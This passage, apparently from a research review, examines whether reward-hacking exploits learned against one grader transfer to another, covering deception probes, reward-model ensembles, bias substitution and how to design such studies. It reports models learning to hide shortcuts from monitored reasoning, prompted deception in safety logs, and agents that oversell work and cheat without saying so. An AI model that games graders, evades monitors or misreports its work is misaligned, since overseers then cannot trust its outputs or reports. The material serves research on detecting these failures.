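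Instructions also mislead detectors. In the basic version of the character test, true answers came from a plain assistant and false ones from a character, so a probe could tell them apart by the instructions alone. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's instructions, one probe's score fell from 86% to 44% and another's from 90% to 33%. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. Seven of the eight probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, which suggests that they partly measured whether an answer obeyed instructions. The researchers then trained a probe on data that included cases where the instructions called for a false answer, and it scored 98% when both answers came after the character's instructions.

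Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. They conclude that such probes capture an intent to deceive rather than particular content. If so, the probes may be poorly suited to detecting errors that survived training without that intent.

### From spontaneous to instructed deception, and back

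Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on the other, using Llama 3.1 70B. The instructed prompts told the model to fabricate or omit something. The spontaneous ones only gave it a reason to, for example by asking it to compile a factory's safety log when reporting an injury would bring heavy fines. These are the accuracies, averaged equally over honest and deceptive answers:

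| | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructed deception | 100% | 89.3% |
| Trained on spontaneous deception | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98.0% accurate at detecting instructed deception, compared with 89.3% for the reverse. Much of that difference arises because spontaneous deception was harder to detect even for probes trained on it. Compared with probes trained on the same kind of deception they were tested on, the transferred probes were 2 points less accurate on instructed deception and about 4 points less accurate on spontaneous deception.

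The asymmetry was much larger when the probes also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. Probes trained on instructed deception correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception correctly identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the plainer traces of instructed deception. Another explanation is that the labels for instructed deception came from the instruction, so a probe could learn features of the instruction that are absent when the model deceives on its own. A model judge labeled each answer for spontaneous deception, which gave the probe less opportunity to rely on such features.

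The two kinds of deception still partly overlap inside this model. Luikham computed the direction in which deception shifted the model's activations in each setting, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and chance is about 0.01. Pushing the activations along the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on the spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. Instructed deception was therefore more useful for causing spontaneous deception, even though it was less useful for detecting it. These results come from a single model, and its spontaneous lies came from incentives in a prompt, not from training against a grader.

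Spontaneous deception can also be hard to label. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied using lie detectors to decide which outputs an expensive grader should check. In one of their unprompted examples, a religious leader asks an AI about the safety of donation shipments. The answer labeled truthful and the one labeled deceptive both praise the system's safety record, then admit that explosives passed through it undetected. The detector gave each answer a 9% probability of being a lie. The researchers count this as a missed lie, but a careful human grader might also struggle to say which answer was deceptive.

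## Do exploits learned under one protocol work under another?

Exploits learned under one protocol often partly work under another, because graders share many weaknesses. But grading existing outputs under a new protocol doesn't show how the model would behave if it were trained under that protocol. With further training, the model can learn to exploit weaknesses that few of its current outputs exploit.

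### Regrading and retraining

In the earlier three-error example, hurried raters accept 10% of wrong programs with obvious faults, 60% of those that fail only on untested cases and 90% of those too long to check. Suppose other raters have enough time to read the long programs and accept only 20% of the wrong ones. They run the same kinds of test as the hurried raters, so they accept the other two kinds of wrong program just as often.

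| Wrong programs | Obvious fault | Fails only on untested cases | Too long to check | Hurried raters accept | Unhurried raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 10% | 28% | 21% |
| After 2 rounds with hurried raters | 4% | 45% | 51% | 73% | 38% |
| After 10 rounds with hurried raters | 0% | 3% | 97% | 89% | 21% |
| After 2 rounds with hurried raters, then 2 with unhurried ones | 0% | 89% | 11% | 63% | 55% |

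Two rounds of training raise the false positive rate by 45 percentage points among hurried raters and by 17 among unhurried ones. So 17 points of the increase appear under both protocols and 28 only under the hurried one. Those 28 points come entirely from the overlong programs. Their share rises by 40.6 points, and hurried raters accept them 70 points more often than unhurried raters do (0.406 × 70 ≈ 28).

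To calculate this for any two protocols, let Δₖ be the change in the share of error kind k during training. Let aₖ be the rate at which graders accept that kind under the training protocol, and bₖ the rate under the new one. The fraction of the gain that transfers is

(Δ₁b₁ + Δ₂b₂ + …) / (Δ₁a₁ + Δ₂a₂ + …)

Transfer is 47% after one round, 37% after two and almost nothing after ten. It falls because training moves from an exploit that works under both protocols to one that works under only the first, even though neither protocol changes. A single measurement of transfer would therefore depend on how long training had run. The formula also assumes that the acceptance rate within each kind stays fixed, which may not hold if selection acts within kinds too.

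In the table's last row, unhurried raters accept 38% of the wrong programs when they first see them. Two rounds of training the model on their verdicts raise the rate to 55%, and further rounds push it toward 60%. Overlong programs become less common, and errors on untested cases replace them.

The result after ten rounds is even more misleading, because it suggests that extra time solves the problem. Unhurried raters accept 21% of those wrong programs, the same share as before any training. But four rounds of training with unhurried raters would raise their false positive rate to about half, because the share of errors that fall on untested cases would grow from 3% to 74%. Training would also make correct programs more common, so raters could still accept fewer wrong programs overall.

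### How much reward models have in common

Reward models offer the best measurements of how outputs optimized for one grader score with another. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how well an output chosen by one reward model would score with a different one. They pretrained the same kind of language model (gave it its initial training on general text) five times, each with a different random seed, which changed the model's starting parameters and the sample of text it saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models.

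On ordinary comparisons, the 25 were nearly interchangeable. The largest version's accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The researchers then had a language model write 64 summaries of each Reddit post, let one reward model pick its favorite, and had the other reward models score that favorite:

| Summary and scorer | Average score | Share of the gain |
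|---|---|---|
| A summary with no selection | 0.67 | |
| The favorite, scored by the reward model that picked it | 2.88 | 100% |
| The favorite, scored by others with the same pretraining | 2.63 | 89% |
| The favorite, scored by others with different pretraining | 2.35 | 76% |

For chatbot answers, when the best of 32 was chosen, the corresponding shares were 89% and 81%. Reward models with different pretraining gave the top score to the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, but each still gave high scores to the summaries the others ranked first.

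Some of the shared gain is presumably real improvement, which any competent grader would reward, and some comes from errors that all the reward models make. The scores can't separate the two, so these percentages don't measure the share of exploits that transfer. The missing 11% or 24% is easier to interpret, because it reflects what only the selecting reward model, or others with its pretraining, would reward.

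The transferred share hardly changed with more selection, unlike in the three-error example. When the reward models had different pretraining, it was 76% for both the best of two summaries and the best of 64. But picking the best of 64 is fairly mild optimization, and reinforcement learning moved the language model much further. The reward models then agreed less about how to rank its outputs. Agreement fell most when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining.

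### What an ensemble can't remove

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should make each one's mistakes harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by training a chatbot on the average score of five reward models, then scoring its answers with a larger reward model. These are the results for their smallest reward models, at two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

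| Source of the reward | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five with the same pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five with different pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 |

An ensemble whose models had different pretraining gave much better protection than one whose models differed only in fine-tuning. Its score still fell when the weaker penalty allowed more optimization.

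Some exploits still worked against the ensemble because most or all of its reward models favored them. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training, they made up roughly 50% of answers when the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passages they copied from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but not nearly as long as those that training produced. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, which left fewer numbers to get wrong.

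Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same way once outputs look unlike anything in their training data. If so, disagreement between the models can't be used to detect the problem. The list result also shows a weakness of averaging, since the average drove lists up to the same level even though two members did not when used alone.

Coste and colleagues were more hopeful about ensembles, although their five reward models differed only in fine-tuning. When some labels were wrong, averaging the models' scores still led to a decline in quality in best-of-n sampling, but taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods needed a penalty of only 0.01 for moving away from the starting model to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also held back real improvement.

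The source of the labels may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a larger reward model and flipped some at random. Random flips favor no particular feature, so they don't push every reward model in the ensemble toward the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which may consistently favor certain features. The studies also used different models, tasks and evaluators, so this explanation is untested.

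Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out why the distinction between shared and separate errors matters so much. Suppose that each judge's error has a shared part, c, and an independent part, u. With J judges:

- variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding judges reduces only the independent part of the error. If the shared and independent parts each have a variance of 1, a single judge's error has a variance of 2. Averaging four judges lowers it to 1.25, and no number of judges can lower it below 1. Four such judges therefore reduce the variance only as much as 1.6 judges with fully independent errors would.

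The formula for disagreement doesn't include the error that all the judges share. If every judge gives an undeserved extra point for a bulleted list, the scores look the same as they would if lists deserved the point, so no analysis of the scores alone can expose the error. Finding it requires outside evidence, such as an answer key.

Searching more outputs makes a shared error worse. If errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the winning output's expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), apart from any fixed offset, where K is the number of candidates and v is the variance of the average error. This limit keeps rising as candidates are added, and adding judges can lower v only to Var(c), the variance of the error the judges share.

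In an audit of real judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's mistakes look like errors that all four judges share.

Another test of selection used 120 grade-school math problems with known answers. A small model that rarely got them right wrote 32 solutions to each, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Choosing the solution with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct one for only 10% of the problems. That was 2.8 percentage points better than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. More elaborate ways of combining the five scores were not measurably better than the plain average.

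### A large change in scores is not transfer

A change of protocol can change scores drastically even without an exploit. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026), four open models wrote treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The same models then graded all the recommendations from 0 to 100, once with a patient-specific rubric and once without a rubric.

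Scores were lower with the rubric. The average drop ranged across model graders from 22.3 points (Nemotron) to 45.7 (Gemma-4). It also varied by question, from 7.7 points for whether the treatment suited the patient's other illnesses to 49.6 for whether it met the reimbursement rules of South Korea's health insurance. Without the rubric, average scores were between 74 and 78 on every question.

This shows that the graders were sensitive to the protocol, but not whether exploits transfer, because nobody had optimized the recommendations for either protocol. Measuring transfer requires knowing how much training raised scores under one protocol and how much of that rise remained under the other. A change in average score measures neither. If the rubric took 46 points off every recommendation, their order would stay the same, and selection under either protocol would pick the same ones.

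Changes in ranking are more informative. Graders scored Gemma-4's recommendations above those of another model, Qwen-3.5, on all seven questions without the rubric, but below them on all seven with it. Training under the two protocols could therefore favor different kinds of answers, although the study didn't train any models.

The rubric also widened the gap between recommendations written with and without reference documents, from 10–17 points to 20–72 points. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the documents' overlap with the rubric. The gap could reflect better treatment advice, closer agreement with the rubric, or both.

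Even the effect of the rubric is uncertain, because the scoring format changed along with it, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the format from the rubric's content. Graders with the rubric gave each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and the researchers converted the total to a percentage. Graders without it gave a single number from 0 to 100.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

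Developers often respond to an exploit by changing the reward and training again. If a chatbot pads its answers, for example, they might subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO on the scores of a reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They used three values of λ and repeated the training four times with each:

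| | No length penalty (λ = 0) | Largest length penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence while getting more answers wrong, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause these problems. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, did not change, and sycophancy did not change measurably.

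Lamparth and colleagues propose that the length penalty shifted training from favoring longer answers to favoring more confident ones. Hedges such as "I may be wrong, but" add length, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so dropping hedges can both reduce the penalty and raise the score. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers might have hurt accuracy in another way, for example by leaving the model less room to work toward an answer. The result is stronger evidence that the penalty had a harmful side effect than that it caused a shift toward confidence.

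Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of examples would not reliably catch such a problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models for which the same correction gets identical results on the same test set. After training with the corrected reward, one model improves without developing a new bias, another improves but develops one, a third develops one without improving, and the last gets worse without developing one. Including the true quality of every example in the test set would not distinguish these cases, because the examples don't come from the models that training will produce.

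A published correction for length failed in a related way when tested on five reward models. Across all the answers to a set of chatbot questions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same question, and length still influenced which answer won. In these comparisons, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers to the chatbot questions, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On math problems, all five favored longer answers, and with one reward model, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

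Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve measured an improvement in the quality of an optimized model's outputs but did not track enough other features, such as confidence or sycophancy.

### Fewer admissions, more silent shortcuts

Training can also reduce the visible signs of an exploit while the exploit continues. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model under such pressure can learn not to mention its shortcuts.

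During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the last two figures count the same shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have seen a large improvement, even though the total had risen.

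In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't cover the number of shortcuts, so it doesn't show that the pressure also caused the 26% increase in them. The first run was also small and not part of training any production model.

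In the length experiment, subtracting points for tokens made answers shorter, since an answer can't hide its length. Google's run differs because a model under pressure on its reasoning can stop admitting to a shortcut while still taking it. A later grader who relied on those admissions would have less evidence than before, so training under one protocol would have weakened another.

### What predicts transfer

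An exploit is most likely to work on a new grader if that grader lacks the same information as the old one. Lang and colleagues' software assistant could hide its error messages from any rater who saw only the log, however careful that rater was. In the diabetes study, all four model graders gave higher scores on average when they had no rubric. Switching between them would probably not have exposed a recommendation that broke the reimbursement rules, but giving any of them the rules might have.

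An exploit can also work under a new grader when both graders have the information to catch it but tend not to use it. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs using a reward based on two simple tests, and the resulting programs got past people who wrote simple tests of their own. Kirchner and colleagues' pilot suggests that flaws selected to fool a small verifier also fooled hurried people. The weak and strong graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' study gave undeserved credit in the same broad ways, though not equally often. In such cases, changing the grader does little unless the new one checks something different.

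A second grader can also look more independent than it is if it shares training data with the first. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their optimized models with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen those preferences. PaLM 2's ratings fell more under heavy optimization. The larger reward model had apparently learned some of the same errors as the reward models used for optimization, so it overrated outputs that exploited them. Different pretraining reduced the overlap between reward models, but all 25 had learned from the same people's choices.

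All three features help predict how a new grader will judge finished outputs. Predicting the result of retraining also means looking at errors that are still rare. In the three-error example, unhurried raters had a 21% false positive rate on the model's current programs but accepted 60% of errors on untested cases, and the 60% figure was the better warning of what retraining would produce.

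## How should a study be designed so that its findings carry over?

A study can measure how far its findings carry over by training models under two grading protocols, then grading their outputs under both and under a third not used in training. Statisticians call this a crossed design because it pairs every source of outputs with every grading protocol. Adding outputs from models prompted to deceive shows whether such models can substitute for the trained ones.

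### Five sources of outputs, three protocols

Suppose that raters review programs. Under protocol A, they have ten minutes and write their own tests. Protocol B gives them 30 minutes and changes nothing else, so that the researchers can attribute a difference between A and B to the extra time. Protocol C gives them ten minutes and a ready-made set of large inputs to try. Five models write programs for the same problems, and these are invented false positive rates:

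| Source of the programs | Graded under A | Graded under B | Graded under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Prompted deceiver | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Prompted deceiver told about A | 42% | 34% | 35% |
| Model trained under A | 48% | 39% | 36% |
| Model trained under B | 37% | 46% | 36% |

Each question about transfer needs its own comparison:

| Question | Cells to compare | Answer in this example |
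|---|---|---|
| Does training under A help wrong programs pass A? | Trained under A and untrained, both graded under A | Yes, by 18 points |
| Does that gain carry over to B? | The same two models, graded under B | Half of it does (9 points) |
| Do errors adapt to the training protocol? | The two trained models, graded under A and B | Yes, each has the higher rate under its own protocol |
| Would training under B avoid the problem? | Trained under B and untrained, both graded under B | No, the rate still rises by 16 points |
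| Does the gain reach a protocol unused in training? | Both trained models and the untrained one, graded under C | Yes, by 6 points |
| Can a description of A replace training? | Deceiver told about A and model trained under A, both graded under A | Only partly (42% against 48%) |

A researcher who only regraded the A-trained model's programs would see the rate fall from 48% to 39% under B and might recommend switching to B. Results from the model trained under B show that most of this improvement would disappear after retraining. Protocol C counts as unused only if it plays no part in any training decision, including when to stop.

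The description of A raises the deceiver's rate by 8 points under A but by only 1 point under B. The study should also record what kinds of error each model makes, since models with equal rates can make different kinds of error.

Information about a grader can change a model's behavior even without an instruction to deceive. *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn credit. A study could separate the effect of the information from that of the instruction by adding a model that is told about protocol A but instructed to work honestly.

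Radiology researchers face a similar problem when they compare two kinds of scan. According to *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, they most often have every reader judge every case under each test, the most efficient design for a given number of readers and cases. But a rater who finds a bug in ten minutes will probably remember it when the same program comes back with a 30-minute limit. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that radiology studies often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case. Researchers could instead have different raters grade the same programs under each protocol, but they would then need many raters, assigned at random, to keep differences between people from looking like differences between protocols.

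### Controls

A study should compare the approval-trained model with one trained on gold labels as well as with the untrained model, because training can make errors harder to spot even when nobody rewards approval. Suppose raters using protocol A accept 30% of the untrained model's wrong programs, 36% of the gold-trained model's and 48% of the approval-trained model's. Then 6 points of the 18-point increase come from training in general and 12 from training for approval.

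The comparison should cover only questions that every model got wrong, so that the wrong outputs are matched for difficulty. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a program. They should also see correct programs mixed in at random, because otherwise they could do well by rejecting everything.

Transfer can shrink as training continues, as in the three-error example, so researchers should grade outputs from several points in training and compare the A-trained and B-trained models after similar amounts of optimization. Otherwise, the model that has learned more slowly may look safer. Similarly, Yang and colleagues tracked the training reward to check that their remedy for exploits wasn't just slowing training.

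Before training, researchers should check that the model and the reward model each receive enough information to do the task honestly. Missing text undermined Wen and colleagues' reading results. One way to check is to give a strong model the exact input the trained model will receive and see whether it can find the right answer.

Each kind of training also needs several runs, since chance can determine whether a model discovers an exploit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests two further safeguards, a null test and an equivalence test. In a null test, researchers compare two samples from the same model and should find no difference. They would need an equivalence test before claiming that an exploit does not transfer, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish that any difference is negligible. For this test,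 they decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

### How many outputs this takes

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 48%, about the size of the rise that Wen and colleagues found for programs. By convention, the study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which is its power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no change. The number of wrong outputs needed in each group is roughly

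n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. The formula gives 111, and a slightly more exact version gives 114. Wen and colleagues had about 100.

Testing whether the rise is smaller under another protocol requires far more wrong outputs. If the rate under B goes from 30% to 39%, the researcher has to detect a 9-point difference between two rises, each of which is a difference between two noisy rates. The formula then has four terms in the brackets and divides by 0.09², which gives about 880 wrong outputs in each of four cells, or 3,520 in total, compared with 228 for the single rise.

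The statistician Andrew Gelman explains the general rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With the same total sample, a difference between two effects has twice the standard error of one effect. If it is also half as large, it is four times harder to distinguish from noise, and the sample has to be 4² = 16 times as large. The more an exploit transfers, the harder it is to show that the transfer is incomplete:

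| Rate under B after training | Share of the 18-point rise that carries over | Wrong outputs needed per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | about 210 |
| 39% | Half | about 880 |
| 42% | Two-thirds | about 1,990 |

Wen and colleagues' raters spent about nine minutes on each program. At that pace, 228 verdicts on incorrect programs take 34 hours and 3,520 take 528 hours, and including correct programs would add to those totals. This workload helps explain why most studies use a single protocol.

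Smaller studies can easily give the wrong answer. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other isn't. With 114 outputs per group, a real rise from 30% to 39% would not be significant about 70% of the time. A researcher could then report that an exploit worked only under A, even though half the gain had carried over to B.

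Grading the same outputs under both protocols reduces the number of verdicts needed. If the verdicts on a program under A and B have a correlation of 0.5, about 440 wrong programs from each model are enough, and the total falls from 3,520 verdicts to 1,760. The models should also answer the same questions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found that using separate items for two systems increased the variance in nearly all its comparisons.

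A study that makes several comparisons needs a larger sample. Six independent comparisons at the 5% level could produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison made, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. The strictest threshold in a correction for six comparisons would raise the required sample size from 880 to about 1,360.

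Several outputs for the same question also provide less information than the same number of outputs for different questions. With m outputs per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large to be as informative. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times, and this factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the top of that range, 13 repeats provided little more information than one.

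Model graders are much cheaper than people, but a study that uses only one can't make up for it by grading more outputs. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged the safety of 141 chatbot responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%. In the paper's safety and ideology examples, standard errors that ignored such variation were 53–70% too small.

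Messing recommends a small crossed pilot study to find out which factors matter. He projects that three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one version. Using five versions and repeating every judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

### Two graders for every output

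A less demanding approach, which researchers took up in 2026, is to score each task with one grader that is easy to game and one that is more robust, then measure the gap between the two scores. Suppose an agent has to improve a spam filter's instructions and can see the test messages. It could paste those messages into the instructions as examples. The gameable grader would count how many test messages the filter labels correctly, while the robust one would do the same with new messages.

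A robust grader may simply be stricter than a gameable one, so the gap between their scores needs to be compared with the gap for an untrained model. If the gameable grader gives an untrained model 70 points and a trained one 90, while the robust grader gives them 60 and 65, the gap grows from 10 points to 25. So 15 of the 20 points gained with the gameable grader did not show up with the robust one. This comparison is the crossed design with only two models and two protocols.

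The gap between visible and hidden tests in SpecBench and the exploitation rate for rubrics are both based on this idea. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a much larger gap between public and hidden scores in runs that a model judge had labeled as reward hacking. The judge had seen the hidden scores, so the researchers treat this result as a check that the labels make sense rather than as independent confirmation.

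In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared scores with and without a shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1. One task was to work out from data which variables caused which. The program that generated the data listed causes before their effects, and a method that relied on this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. In another case, an empty submission received full marks, so a score can be misleading even if the agent did nothing to exploit the grader.

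Their five comparisons gave gaps of 0.45 to 1.00. These were cases where a comparison happened to be available, so they show how large the inflation can be but not how common it is. The smallest gap is also less certain, because it is the difference between the average for answers that closely matched a published source (0.850) and the average for the rest (0.403), and those groups may have differed in other ways.

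### When the robust grader is fooled too

An error that raises the training grader's score and the reference panel's score equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues used the same rubrics for both, so they needed judges without a rubric to find what the rubrics left out.

A robust grader can also understate the damage if it resembles the training grader. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised coverage by 5 points, but appropriateness fell by 28 points on criteria kept out of training. The loss was smaller when measured by a judge from the same model family as the training grader. In dialogue and writing, however, both of the study's main judges preferred the trained model.

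In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described related problems in everyday work in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He found that agents often oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and cheated on very hard tasks without making this clear. On some kinds of task, he saw cheating in well over half of cases. In one project, he asked a model to merge several solutions and describe how they differed. The model didn't clearly flag that one solution was cheating, but said so immediately when he asked.

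Reviews by a second AI helped, but a misleading write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Reviewers missed cheating much more often without such instructions. Their assessments could also correlate poorly with real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated accomplished less but looked better. A reviewer that reads the agent's own account is therefore a weak choice when a study needs a robust grader.

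These observations come from one person, Greenblatt, and are mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks that were difficult to check. He says he often couldn't tell misalignment from lack of skill. He suspects that flawed grading in training caused much of the behavior, but he had no models trained under different protocols to compare. He also thought it about 70% likely that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

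The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes the behavior as a set of reflexes that were rewarded in training and persist where they no longer help. In the discussion of the post, a critic argues that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The disagreement matters for transfer because reflexes should look much the same under any protocol, while adaptation should change when the model learns that the grader has changed. Researchers could test this by telling a trained model about a different protocol and checking whether its errors change.

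### What a paper should report

In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the US standards agency, said that consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". A paper on outputs trained for approval should include at least these details, for training and for the final evaluation:

| Subject | Details to report |
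|---|---|
| Graders | Who they were, how many there were, and how researchers selected, trained and paid them |
| Protocol | What graders saw, their full instructions, time limit, tools and answer scale |
| Model's information | Everything the model and the reward model received, including length limits, and what the model knew about its grader |
| Optimization | The reward, the number of training runs, and how far each model moved from its starting point |
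| Results | Verdicts on correct and wrong outputs separately, with the number of questions and the source of the gold labels |

A study should also report the software around each agent. When *BAITBENCH* moved two agents from their usual software to a shared system, the rate of reward hacking rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over matched settings. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping complete records of agents' actions and repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents, software or scoring change.

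### What readers may generalize

A study's findings generalize only across the things it varied. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a radiology study's conclusions can extend to new image readers and new patients if both samples are representative and the analysis accounts for variation in both. Similarly, a grading study with many raters and many questions can support claims about similar raters and questions. But if it used one protocol, it has a sample of one protocol, however many outputs the raters graded. Switching from human raters to models also counts as a new protocol. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found systematic differences between the two and warns that a scale validated with human raters may not be valid for model raters.

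A finding that a weakness exists is more likely to carry over than a measurement of its size. If training taught a model to hide errors that two simple tests miss, readers can expect the same danger wherever graders rely on similar tests. The 18-point rise may not recur, because its size depends on the model, the task and the amount of training. To show that errors have adapted to one protocol, a study needs to compare models trained under at least two.

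If a model prompted to deceive a grader succeeds, the grader can be fooled. If it fails, a model trained against that grader might still succeed. Similarly, raters with a low false positive rate may have a higher one after a developer trains a model on their verdicts, so the developer has to measure the rate again.
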